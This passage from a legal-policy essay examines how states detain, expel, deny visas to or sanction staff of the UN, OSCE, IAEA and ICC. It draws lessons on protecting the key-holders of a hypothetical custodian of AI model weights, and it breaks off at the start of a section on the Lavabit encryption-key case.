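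One public health expert was detained even though, his wife told Human Rights Watch, the Houthi health ministry had approved and supervised all of his projects. Ammar Nasser, a WFP security officer who had returned from several months' work in Gaza, was among those seized on 31 August. When al-Houthi accused the WFP in October, he singled out its safety and security officer.

Hiring key-holders from the host's own population would therefore carry a particular risk for a custodian. A foreign key-holder can leave when relations deteriorate, if the host lets her, and take her knowledge of the key with her.

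### What the UN did

The UN has demanded the detainees' release after every wave of arrests. Tom Fletcher, its relief chief, travelled to Yemen in November 2026 and planned to repeat the demand there. The demands have kept the cases in public view, but the number of detainees has stayed close to 70.

Negotiation has achieved slightly more. After the August 2025 raids, the UN admitted in a statement published by OSESGY, the envoy's office, that the arrests had continued despite a year of "sustained engagement and assurances sought". Between May 2024 and mid-2026, the Houthis released only seven of the UN and civil society workers they had detained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen*. They also freed a WFP employee shortly before October 2026. It is unclear whether the talks led to these releases.

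In early 2025 the UN suspended its activities in Saada, a northern governorate, because of the arrests and the continuing danger to staff. The suspension took some people out of danger but did not deter the Houthis, who made their largest wave of arrests about six months later. It also reduced aid to Saada. In July 2024, 15 UN and other aid groups worked in 14 districts of the governorate. A year later, two groups worked in three districts, and food experts projected that most of the population would face emergency levels of hunger. The American terrorist designation of the Houthis and cuts in foreign aid also contributed to the withdrawal.

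In September 2025 the UN moved the office of its resident coordinator, its most senior development official in the country, from Sanaa to Aden, where the recognized government is based. This put the leadership out of the Houthis' reach but did not free the staff already in prison. The Houthis kept control of several UN offices, laptops, routers and vehicles. One aid worker described waking up to find that "you don't have an office, don't have equipment, you don't have a team".

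The Houthis took the machines quickly, which suggests that locking a key share in an inviolable office might not protect it. A copy of the share elsewhere would let the custodian continue its work but would not keep the seized share secret.

### A detaining power that is not a recognized government

Yemen is a party to the General Convention, but the UN recognizes the government in Aden as Yemen's representative, and that government holds none of the detainees and agrees with the UN about them. When el Shami's death became known, its prime minister condemned it and held the Houthis fully responsible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yemeni UN employee dies in Houthi detention, sparking calls for investigation*.

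This makes the procedure in Section 30 almost useless, because the member state is not in dispute with the UN. An advisory opinion against Yemen would be addressed to ministers in Aden, who cannot release the detained staff. International law would not normally hold Yemen responsible for the Houthis' conduct either. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a rebel movement's acts become the state's acts only if the movement becomes the new government or founds a new state.

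The UN can still cite the Houthi foreign ministry's promise to respect the convention. It also relies on human rights law, and Dujarric has said the Houthi authorities are responsible for the safety of everyone they detain. Human Rights Watch also argues from Yemeni criminal procedure, which the Houthis claim to follow.

These arguments avoid the question of recognition, but they offer less protection than immunity. Anyone who demands a prompt and fair trial accepts that a trial may take place, whereas immunity should prevent one. UN agencies have kept the stronger position by calling the laying of charges itself "unacceptable" (OSESGY's *Principals of Affected United Nations entities and International Non-Governmental Organizations*).

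The Houthis also have less to lose than most governments, because they have no UN seat or vote to protect and the United States already lists them as a terrorist organization. Oman, which has mediated between the Houthis and their opponents, may have more influence over them than any court. A custodian's headquarters agreement would have the same weakness if the host government lost control of the city where the key-holders worked.

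### The OSCE monitors in Donetsk and Luhansk

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has faced a similar problem in Ukraine. Its monitoring mission reported on the fighting in the east of the country from 2014 until 31 March 2022, when its mandate ended because Russia had blocked an extension. In April 2022, Russian-backed authorities detained three of the mission's Ukrainian employees, Maksym Petrov and Dmytro Shabanov in Luhansk and Vadym Golda in Donetsk.

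In September 2022 a court in Luhansk sentenced Petrov and Shabanov to 13 years in prison for treason. In July 2024 a court in Donetsk sentenced Golda to 14 years for espionage. All three were still in custody at the end of 2025. The charges relied on a resemblance between the mission's work and spying that was even closer than in Yemen, because the mission's job was to record where the armed forces and their weapons were and report it abroad.

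The OSCE monitors' immunity had a weaker legal basis. The OSCE has no founding treaty like the UN Charter, and the General Convention does not cover it. Its staff in Ukraine relied on the OSCE's 2014 agreement with the Ukrainian government. The authorities in Luhansk and Donetsk had never signed it. The monitors' functional immunity for official acts should have outlasted the mission, but by the time of the arrests the mission had lost its mandate and was closing down.

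Recognition would not necessarily have solved the problem. Russia, a recognized state and OSCE participant, has claimed both regions as its own territory since September 2022 but has not set aside the convictions that courts there imposed on the three men.

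## Israel's restrictions on United Nations staff and the 2025 advisory opinion

While the Houthis and the Russian-backed authorities in Ukraine detained international staff, Israel has more often refused them visas, ordered them to leave or withheld the permits that local employees need to move around. It tightened these restrictions after 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed more than 1,200 people. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had to the UN in the occupied Palestinian territory, which consists of Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and the Court gave its advisory opinion on 22 October 2025.

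### Visas, permits and expulsions

Some of the visa refusals began before the war. The United Nations reported in its written statement to the Court that Israel had issued no visas since 2018 to the international staff of the UN human rights office for the territory, who work from Jordan instead.

After October 2023, Israel's restrictions extended to the UN's most senior officials. In March 2024 Israel refused to let Philippe Lazzarini into Gaza as head of UNRWA, the UN agency that runs schools, clinics and aid for Palestinian refugees. On 2 October 2024 its foreign ministry declared Secretary-General António Guterres persona non grata. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) lists both measures among the facts of the case.

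On 28 October 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed two laws against UNRWA. One bars the agency from operating on Israeli territory, which in Israel's view includes East Jerusalem. The other forbids Israeli authorities from having any contact with the agency, so they probably cannot issue visas to its staff or coordinate their travel. When the laws took effect on 30 January 2025, UNRWA had to leave its East Jerusalem compound. Its last international staff left Gaza on 27 March, according to the United Nations' written replies to the judges (2025). About 12,000 Palestinian employees continued its services there.

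In July 2025 Israel indicated that it would not extend the visa of Jonathan Whittall, who ran work in the territory for OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. An OCHA spokesperson told Singh (2025), in *Israel will not renew visa of top UN humanitarian official*, that this came immediately after Whittall spoke at a press briefing about starving people being killed while trying to reach food. She added that UN staff were getting shorter visas than usual and that Israel was withholding the permits Palestinian staff needed to enter East Jerusalem. The heads of the human rights office and UNRWA had also failed to get new visas, according to The National (2025).

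On 23 July, Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, told the Security Council that Whittall would leave by 29 July and that OCHA's international staff would now get visas for only one month at a time (UNifeed, *UN / Palestinian Question*, 2025). Short visas put pressure on an official without a formal refusal, because she has to reapply every few weeks to the government she may be criticizing. A host could use the same method on a key-holder by letting her visa expire just before a release.

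Staff who did get into Gaza could not move freely. Between 2 March and 30 April 2025, the UN and its partners planned 408 aid movements that required coordination with Israel. Israel denied 243 and facilitated 133, or 33 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of movements from the start of the war to mid-January 2025. The UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, told the Security Council that emergency medical teams accounted for 56 per cent of refusals of entry to Gaza in 2025 (Naharnet, *Israel refuses to renew visas for heads of at least 3 UN*, 2025).

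### Israel's reasons

Israel mainly accused Whittall of bias. Foreign Minister Gideon Saar said he had spread false reports and broken the UN's own rules on neutrality. The ministry also complained that OCHA had inflated casualty figures and undercounted aid trucks, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel to expel senior UN official over bias on Gaza war* (2025). It cited Fletcher's claim, later withdrawn, that 14,000 babies could die within two days. These complaints concern what officials said in their jobs, and functional immunity covers official words even when they are wrong. Danon made the graver accusation that key OCHA employees had strong ties to Hamas and that some had taken part in the 7 October attack, conduct that no official function could include.

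The accusations against UNRWA were more detailed, and *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Sebutinde* (Sebutinde, 2025) sets them out. In early 2024 Israel gave details of 12 UNRWA employees who it said had taken part in the attack, and alleged that another 30 had assisted. It also claimed that at least 1,462 of the agency's 12,521 employees in Gaza, about 12 per cent, belonged to Hamas, Islamic Jihad or other armed factions. It alleged that Hamas had placed weapons, hideouts or command centres in or next to at least 32 UNRWA facilities.

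Israel reached the figure of 1,462 by checking a staff list that UNRWA had supplied under General Convention procedures. A host could likewise search a custodian's staff list for people to accuse or pressure.

The UN's internal investigators examined 19 employees. They concluded that nine might have been involved in the attack, and the UN dismissed those nine. They found insufficient or no evidence against the other ten. A separate review of UNRWA's neutrality, led by former French foreign minister Catherine Colonna, found that the agency had more developed safeguards than comparable bodies, but that problems persisted, such as staff airing political views in public. It proposed 50 improvements.

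The nine dismissals neither confirm nor refute Israel's count of 1,462 members of armed groups, because the investigators asked only who had joined one attack. The United Nations told the Court that it had asked Israel for evidence and might be unable to establish the facts without it.

### What the Court held about staff

The Court held, by ten votes to one, that Israel must fully respect the privileges and immunities of UN officials and experts on mission in and in relation to the occupied territory. The General Convention continues to apply during armed conflict, and Israel joined it in 1949 without reservations. The Court did not rule on whether Israel had broken the law, because the General Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were, but it remarked that Israel's conduct raised "serious concerns".

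The judges reaffirmed their 1999 presumption in favour of the Secretary-General's findings on official acts, and extended it to buildings. The UN decides whether a facility is still its premises, even if it may have lost control of the site in a war. A building's status depends on whether the work done there is part of the mandate of the UN body that runs it. On that test, UNRWA's schools and clinics could qualify as well as its offices, and perhaps a rented server room where a UN custodian stored model weights could too.

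Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026) criticizes the Court for not explaining what counts as a compelling reason to set the presumption aside. An army that sees fighters in a school cannot wait for UN headquarters to decide whether it is still a UN building. The article suggests a UN office that would monitor how premises are used in wartime and quickly advise the Secretary-General whether to waive a site's protection. A staff member who holds decryption keys would worry instead that a host could use this fast procedure to press for a waiver.

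On travel, the Court cited the General Convention's exemption from immigration restrictions and its rule on speedy visas. It added that states must accept the laissez-passer, the UN's own travel document, as valid. The UN had also argued that visa terms must help its work rather than hinder it. The Court did not adopt that wording, nor did it hold that a state must grant every visa. The exemption from immigration restrictions would mean little if a state could refuse entry whenever it liked, but the Convention also assumes that states may require visas.

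The Court was clearer about local employees, who need permits more often than visas. It held that Israel must respect their freedom of movement when they travel on official business, which bears directly on the permits Israel withheld from Palestinian staff who worked in East Jerusalem. It also held that Israel must ensure the safety of UN personnel, 366 of whom the UN had reported killed in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 20 August 2025.

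In its 2025 advisory opinion, the Court accepted that immunity does not cover activities outside a person's functions, and that the UN must prevent and address such abuse. But a state that suspects an official must take the allegation to the UN and cooperate with its internal investigation. The Secretary-General then considers whether to waive immunity, and any remaining disagreement goes to the Court under Section 30. In the meantime, the state has "no right unilaterally to revoke" the immunity.

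How well this procedure protects staff depends on how well the investigation works. The UN depends on the accusing state for evidence, and that state may not want to reveal how its intelligence services obtained it. The state has to trust an organization that is investigating its own employees. A custodian could reduce these problems by agreeing with its host in advance on an outside investigator cleared to see secret evidence.

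### Occupied territory and a state's own territory

A distinction in paragraph 184 limits how far the opinion helps staff elsewhere. The Court said that the UN's presence and activities on Israel's own territory depend on Israel's consent, but that Israel may not decide unilaterally on the UN's presence in occupied territory "in the same way as in its own territory", because it has no sovereignty there.

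It is unclear how far this applies in practice, because Israel controls the routes into the West Bank and Gaza, and the Court did not say whether Israel must let staff cross its own territory to reach a place from which it may not exclude them. Judge Dire Tladi, who voted with the majority, warned in a declaration against any suggestion that Israel has a legal right to make such decisions for territory it occupies unlawfully. Whittall's case is clearer because OCHA's head office is in East Jerusalem, which the Court treats as occupied. The Court's reasoning therefore suggests that Israel could not remove him simply by withdrawing its consent.

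A custodian would almost certainly have its seat on a host's own territory, where the Court's rule favours the host. The host can end an organization's presence by withdrawing consent, but it must still respect the staff's immunity while they are there, and their official acts remain protected after they leave.

The host may also have to end the arrangement in an orderly way. The Court took its rule on consent partly from a 1980 opinion about a World Health Organization office in Egypt. That opinion also required the host and the organization to consult in good faith, negotiate the terms of any move and allow a reasonable period of notice. The notice period might give a custodian enough time to move the encrypted weights and replace the key-holders.

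### Judge Sebutinde's separate opinion

Julia Sebutinde, the Court's vice-president, cast the only vote against its conclusion on UN personnel. She relies on letters that Israel and UNRWA exchanged in June 1967, just after Israel captured the territory. Israel promised to let UNRWA staff move in and out, subject to measures that military security might require. The letters described the arrangement as provisional and in force "until replaced or cancelled". Sebutinde thinks that UNRWA's privileges in Israel came from this agreement and that Israel therefore revoked them lawfully by cancelling it. She accuses the majority of disregarding the agreement's legal significance.

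The text of the letters counts against her reading. In them, Israel recognized that the General Convention, "to which Israel is a party", would govern its relations with UNRWA. Israel had already been bound by the Convention for 18 years, so cancelling the letters could not release it from the Convention. Her reading is more plausible for the practical promises, such as free movement for UNRWA vehicles, which did depend on the letters.

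She also argues that an organization's privileges cover only what it needs to work independently, and that counterterrorism treaties oblige Israel to act against an agency that Hamas has infiltrated. She accepts that a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and that ending cooperation would be lawful if "credible and verifiable evidence" supported it. But she also writes that the Court could not verify Israel's assertions in advisory proceedings, so her conclusion that Israel acted lawfully relies on evidence the Court had not tested. Her doubts about the UN's investigations are more persuasive, since Colonna's review was not meant to decide whether particular accusations were true.

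Christians for Israel's *ICJ's flawed Advisory Opinion on Israel's obligations in Gaza* (2025), written by three lawyers critical of the Court, argues that UNRWA has forfeited its immunities by supporting terrorism. But the General Convention contains no forfeiture clause, and one employee's crime does not remove a colleague's protection.

### Israel's response to the opinion

Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion on the day it appeared, calling it a political attack under the guise of international law. In late December 2025 the Knesset passed another law against UNRWA, which cut off electricity and water to its premises. On 20 January 2026 Israeli bulldozers began demolishing buildings in the agency's East Jerusalem compound. The foreign ministry argued that the site had no immunity because UNRWA no longer had staff or activities there, though Israel had forced the staff to leave.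 Under the Court's presumption, that question was for the UN to decide, and the UN maintained that the compound was still its premises.

Earlier that month, Guterres had warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that he might take the dispute back to the Court if Israel did not reverse its measures. If a new request relied on Section 30, Israel would have to accept the Court's opinion as decisive. The General Assembly had made its 2024 request under Article 96 of the Charter instead.

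### Visas for the UN headquarters in New York

The General Convention requires only that a state deal with visa applications speedily. The United States accepted stricter duties when it agreed to host the UN. Under the Headquarters Agreement of 1947, American authorities may not impede the journeys of UN staff, representatives of member states and others with business at the headquarters, whatever the relations between their governments and the United States. If these people need visas, the United States must grant them free of charge and as promptly as possible.

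Congress approved the agreement with a proviso that nothing in it weakened the United States' right to protect its security. The UN does not accept that this created a security exception. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. On 29 August 2025 the Secretary of State announced that the United States would deny and revoke the visas of Palestinian officials before that year's Assembly session. In *UN experts urge US to grant visas to Palestinian officials*, human rights experts objected that excluding foreign leaders "strikes at the heart" of the Assembly's mission. The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, spoke by video instead.

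Both disputes concerned political representatives, not UN staff, but they show that even a duty to grant visas does not guarantee entry. They also show why it is useful to be able to work from somewhere else. If its security rules allowed, a custodian could let key-holders take part in a release from a second country.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives states far more control over who enters. Under its standard safeguards agreement, which Iran has signed, each inspector needs the state's approval, which the state may withdraw at any time. The agency then proposes someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's director general can refer the matter to its governing board.

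In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. The director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group working there. He condemned the step as disproportionate but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some returned later that summer. By January 2026 inspectors had visited the declared sites that had not been bombed, but not the three main sites that were hit.

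It would be dangerous for a custodian's agreement to give the host the power to approve individuals. If a release needed three of five key shares, the host could block it by withdrawing approval from three key-holders, without arresting anyone or breaking any rule. The custodian could insist that a withdrawal of approval take effect only after a replacement has received a working share.

### Whether a host can declare an international official persona non grata

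A state may declare a foreign diplomat persona non grata at any time and without giving reasons, and the diplomat's government must then recall him or end his functions. The UN maintains that this rule does not apply to its staff, because they are not accredited to the host and no government sent them. If a host objects to an official, it should take its evidence to the Secretary-General, who can investigate and remove her if the complaint is justified.

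Governments have often ignored this view, and Sebutinde infers from such cases that UN staff can stay only while the host consents. She cites Burundi, which expelled a World Health Organization team in 2020 for "unacceptable interference" in its handling of the coronavirus; Ethiopia, which expelled seven UN officials in 2021 for meddling in its affairs; and Mali, which withdrew its consent to a peacekeeping mission in 2023. Mali's case supports a different rule, because the withdrawal closed a whole operation and the Security Council then ended the mandate. The two expulsions are closer to declarations of persona non grata, but they may show only that a government has the power to remove staff, and the UN disputed Ethiopia's right to do so.

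The treaties are better evidence, and they differ.

| Agreement | Entry | Removal of an individual |
|---|---|---|
| General Convention | Exemption from immigration restrictions; quick handling of visa applications | No provision |
| 1947 convention on the specialized agencies | Much the same | Not for official acts; for abuse of residence outside official functions, with the foreign minister's approval after consulting the agency |
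| Headquarters Agreement with the United States | Visas granted free and promptly | Not for official acts; for abuse of residence outside official capacity, with the Secretary of State's approval after consultation |
| Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA | The state approves each inspector | The state may withdraw approval at any time |

Where the drafters wanted hosts to be able to expel staff, they wrote that power into the text and usually limited it to conduct outside the job. This makes it hard to read an unwritten, unlimited power into the General Convention. If a government can expel any official whose work displeases it, it can also influence all the others, which Article 100 of the Charter forbids. This is true even if, as a host could argue, expulsion leaves immunity intact because the official faces no court and stays protected for what she has already done.

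The Court did not settle the question in 2025, as it mentioned the declaration against Guterres but did not rule on it. It did insist that states follow the agreed procedures, which favours the UN's position, at least when a host expels someone for official acts.

A custodian could settle the point by copying the limits in the 1947 texts into its headquarters agreement. The agreement would also need a notice period so that an expelled key-holder could finish a scheduled release or hand over to a successor before leaving.

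## United States sanctions on court officials and a United Nations rapporteur

Visa refusals and expulsions only work against an official who needs to enter or stay in a state. A financial sanction can reach her in another country because it works through the banks and companies that serve her. Since February 2025 the United States has sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In July 2025 it sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, and in October 2026 it sanctioned the ICC itself.

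### What happens to a person on the list

The Office of Foreign Assets Control, part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and organizations whose property Americans must freeze. A person on the list still owns her savings in an American bank but cannot withdraw them without a licence. Americans may not provide her with goods or services, and anyone who wilfully breaks these rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

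The order behind the ICC sanctions also bars the court's officials, employees and agents, and their immediate families, from entering the United States unless the Secretary of State makes an exception, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court* (2025).

Companies outside the United States often withdraw their services too. Many need dollars, American payment networks or American software, and they fear secondary sanctions, which punish non-Americans for dealing with a sanctioned person. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) reports cases of "over-compliance", in which European service providers cut off more than the sanctions required.

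### The measures against the ICC

The dispute is about the court's jurisdiction. Van den Berg (2026) explains in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that the ICC can try nationals of its member states for crimes committed anywhere, and anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States, which is not a member, wants the court to try only members' nationals. But Afghanistan and Palestine have joined, so the court claims jurisdiction over American soldiers in Afghanistan and Israeli leaders responsible for the war in Gaza. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

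President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14203* (Trump, 2025) on 6 February 2025. In it, he accused the court of "illegitimate and baseless actions targeting America and our close ally Israel". He relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets a president freeze foreign property after declaring a national emergency.

The American argument has some force, because a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. The usual reply is that a state may try foreigners for crimes on its own territory and can therefore give that power to an international court. The European Union (EU) adds that the ICC acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute, according to *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

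The prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned under the order, in February 2025. Four judges followed in June, two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August, and two more judges in December. Verfassungsblog (2025) found that the government chose judges for their part in the Israeli and Afghan cases, and spared an Italian judge who helped to reject the Afghanistan investigation in 2019. The United States was therefore punishing judges for their rulings, which are official acts.

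By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 people and groups under the order, according to a State Department count in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). If that count includes Albanese and three Palestinian human rights groups, the other 13 were court officials. This is consistent with the "more than a dozen" judges and prosecutors in CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The sanctioned officials include the court's president, according to Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026).

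On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio vowed to "end the ICC" unless it dropped what he called its threats. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, reports that the measure froze any assets the court had in the United States and gave Americans six months to end their business with it. The full sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. According to Mr. Sanctions, the Treasury also issued licences for some dealings, including telecommunications, office software and pension payments. These licences allow companies to serve the court but do not oblige them to.

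### Effects on judges and staff

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France hours after he made it. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, had joined the 2020 ruling that allowed the Afghanistan investigation. She lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

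Khan lost access to his court email, which ran on Microsoft's software, and his British bank accounts were frozen. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. American employees of the court could face prosecution in the United States, because work for a sanctioned prosecutor could count as a service to him.

### The Albanese litigation

The United States sanctioned Albanese on 9 July 2025, citing her alleged bias and her support for ICC investigations of Americans and Israelis. That October she presented her annual report to the General Assembly by video from Cape Town, although the Headquarters Agreement forbids the United States to impede official travel to UN headquarters.

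Her husband, Massimiliano Calì, and their daughter, reportedly an American citizen, challenged the sanctions in federal court in Washington. They argued that the measures harmed the whole family and violated Albanese's right to free speech. In May 2026 the district judge blocked the sanctions, writing that Albanese "has done nothing more than speak" (Common Dreams, *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!'*, 2026).

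The government appealed, arguing that the judge had interfered with the president's power over foreign policy. On 15 June the appeals court let the sanctions apply again while it considered the case. It did not decide whether the sanctions were lawful (Ben-David, 2026, *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions*). Hillel Neuer, whose organization UN Watch filed a brief in the case and welcomed the order, said two judges had signalled that the free-speech claim was unlikely to succeed.

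Albanese's nationality makes that claim difficult. The Washington Examiner's *UN Rapporteur Albanese faces uphill battle with First Amendment case* notes that she is an Italian who lives in Tunisia and spoke outside the United States. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreigners abroad have no rights under the Constitution. Her daughter's US citizenship may help, but the daughter would still have to show that sanctioning her mother for speech violated her own rights. Albanese was still under sanctions in late November 2026.

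### The New York ruling of 23 November 2026

Another case protected the Americans who work with Albanese. Two US-based groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN) and the Taxpayers Alliance Against Genocide, sued in New York in July 2026. In October, Judge Jesse Furman barred the government from punishing them for working with the ICC. The November ruling made that protection permanent and extended it to all Americans, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory* (Hurowitz, 2026).

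The ruling bars the government from punishing Americans for sharing evidence with the ICC, or for working with Albanese or the three sanctioned Palestinian groups. It relies on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A higher court may narrow it, because the Supreme Court found in 2025 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue orders that protect everyone, not just the people who sued.

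Since the ruling, an American researcher can send Albanese evidence without fear of prosecution. But Albanese and the judges remain on the sanctions list, and she still cannot open an account at an American bank.

### Why the cases turned on free speech

| Case | Who sued | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith v. Trump*, Maine | Two American human rights advocates | Free speech | Order protecting the two since July 2025; the judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026 |
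| *Cali v. Trump*, Washington | Albanese's husband and daughter | Free speech | Sanctions blocked in May 2026; back in force since June, during the appeal |
| DAWN case, New York | Two American groups | Free speech | Protection for all Americans since November 2026 |

None of these rulings rested on immunity. The ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026) describes the Maine case as a dispute over the advocates' right to communicate with the court's prosecutors. The advocates have no immunity of their own. Albanese's immunity belongs to the United Nations, which did not bring the Washington case.

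Three ICC judges are also suing to overturn the sanctions against them and the order itself, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. It would be difficult for them to use immunity because the United States never joined the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, which gives judges diplomatic immunity while they do the court's business. Albanese is in a better position because the United States is a party to the General Convention, which protects her as an expert on mission.

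A free-speech ruling would be little help to a key-holder, because guarding a key or using it on instructions is an act that a judge might not treat as speech. She would instead need a court to accept that the sanction violated her immunity.

### Whether a sanction is legal process

The UN's spokesman called the sanctions on Albanese "unacceptable" and warned that they set a dangerous precedent. The legal objection relies on experts' immunity from "legal process of every kind" under Section 22 of the General Convention. If the Secretary-General finds that Albanese's reports and her contacts with the ICC were part of her mission, national courts should presume he is right.

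There is a good argument that a sanction is legal process. A government department makes a formal decision against a named person because of what she said, and she loses the use of her property, much as she might after losing a lawsuit. If only courts could issue legal process, a state could do by ministerial order what the convention stops it from doing through a judge. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected a similar loophole when it held that an order to produce documents breaches the inviolability of the World Bank's archives just as a search would.

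The United States could reply that legal process ordinarily means a summons or another command to the person concerned. A sanction binds American banks and companies, and does not require Albanese to appear anywhere, answer a charge or pay anything. A state normally decides whom its own companies may deal with.

The International Court of Justice has not settled whether such sanctions count as "legal process". The asset freeze fits the term best, because it takes control of the rapporteur's property in response to her official statements. Another paragraph of Section 22 gives experts the same treatment under currency restrictions as foreign representatives on temporary missions, which would mean little if a state could block all their payments. The ban on services is harder to describe as legal process, and the entry ban is mainly a question of immigration law.

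The UN has another argument that does not depend on the phrase. The Mazilu opinion explained that Section 22 exists to protect experts' independence, and a government that sanctions an expert to make her stop supporting prosecutions is trying to influence her work. The argument would be stronger for a custodian's staff within the UN, because Article 100 of the Charter expressly forbids governments from trying to influence UN staff.

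The UN could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the dispute over Albanese. The United States would have to accept the opinion as decisive because it made no reservation to Section 30 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The International Criminal Court has no equivalent route because it is not part of the UN and has no such treaty with the United States.

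### Why private companies can reach a protected person

An international official can raise immunity as a defence when a state brings her before a court or a state official. When a bank closes her account, there may be no proceeding in which to raise it. The bank relies on its contract with her, and immunity treaties bind states, not banks. To get the account back, she would probably have to sue the bank, and immunity gives her no claim against it.

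A court also needs some power over a defendant, such as the ability to arrest her or seize her property. The United States doesn't need such power over a judge in The Hague if it can threaten the companies that serve her. A European bank must choose between keeping her as a customer and keeping its access to the American market, so it has good commercial reasons to drop her even if it thinks the sanction is unlawful.

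The ICC judges' diplomatic immunity did not help them when their cards were cancelled, because it does not oblige a payment company to serve them.

Sanctions would be a poor way to obtain a key, because they don't give the police physical access to the key-holder. But they could punish her for a past release or deter her from making another. A state other than the host could use them this way if it had enough influence over the banks and technology companies she used.

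If a release depended on an American login service, the service's provider might have to lock out a sanctioned key-holder on the day of the release. A custodian could therefore rehearse releases without relying on any one country's suppliers, and could arrange in advance to pay its staff through a bank that does little business in the United States.

### What the court, its host and the EU have tried

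In September 2025 the ICC paid staff salaries in advance for the rest of the year, in case sanctions on the whole institution stopped payments. That autumn it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a European open-source package. These first steps help the court keep working, but they don't reopen sanctioned judges' personal accounts.

The Netherlands, the court's host state, has relied mainly on diplomacy. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, promised to "stand firm in defence of the court" and said the six-month delay left room for talks. The Dutch have not persuaded the United States to lift the sanctions.

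The EU has not yet used its Blocking Statute to protect the court. This 1996 regulation forbids European companies and residents to comply with the foreign sanctions laws listed in its annex, and lets them recover losses those sanctions cause. The European Commission can exempt a company that would otherwise suffer serious harm. *Defending Justice* (2025), by Al-Haq, one of the sanctioned Palestinian groups, explains that the EU could add Trump's order to the annex.

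Belgium, France, Slovenia, Spain and the European Parliament have called for the statute to be activated. But on 9 November 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, described it as a last resort. The Commission gave no date for activating it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

Experience with American sanctions on Iran suggests that the statute would have limited effect. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company, ended its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm may have to prove it ended such a contract for a reason other than complying with American sanctions. But it also told national courts to weigh the losses the firm would suffer by keeping the contract. *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH*, a commentary on the case, observes that European firms generally prefer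 to obey American law even if they risk large fines in Europe.

TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* similarly argues, in the ICC's case, that the EU cannot make companies put European law ahead of access to American markets. The statute could still help a judge whose bank had little business in the United States, by giving him a legal ground to challenge the closure of his account and giving the bank a reason to resist pressure.

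On 7 December 2026 the ICC's 125 member states agreed to form a contact group of up to 11 countries, including the Netherlands, to seek relief from the sanctions. *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the members did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. But several diplomats had said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states "could be clarified". If the members narrow that power in return for relief, the United States will have changed the court's work without bringing a judge before an American court.

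## The Lavabit case, an order to surrender keys where no immunity applied

Sanctions can punish a key-holder, but a court can order the key-holder to hand over the key. In the summer of 2013, a US federal court ordered Ladar Levison, who owned and ran the email service Lavabit in Dallas, to give the FBI the private keys that protected more than 400,000 users. Levison had no immunity to invoke, unlike the World Bank investigators, who were immune from subpoenas in Canada.

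### The orders about one account

The dispute began on 10 June 2013, when the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Lavabit to hand over records about one customer's email account, such as billing details and log-in times, within ten days. Prosecutors complained that Levison supplied very little of this. The court kept the customer's name secret, but a redaction error in papers released in 2016 confirmed that he was Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency.

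On 28 June a magistrate judge authorized the FBI to install a device on Lavabit's system that would record the account's metadata for 60 days, including who wrote to whom, when, and from which internet address, but not the text of the messages. Lavabit had to provide "all information, facilities, and technical assistance" that the device needed. When FBI agents visited Levison that day, he indicated he could decrypt the information but did not want to "defeat [his] own system". The judge then ordered Lavabit to provide the data unencrypted and threatened it with criminal contempt. Neither order mentioned encryption keys, though prosecutors later maintained that both covered them.

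### What a private key opened

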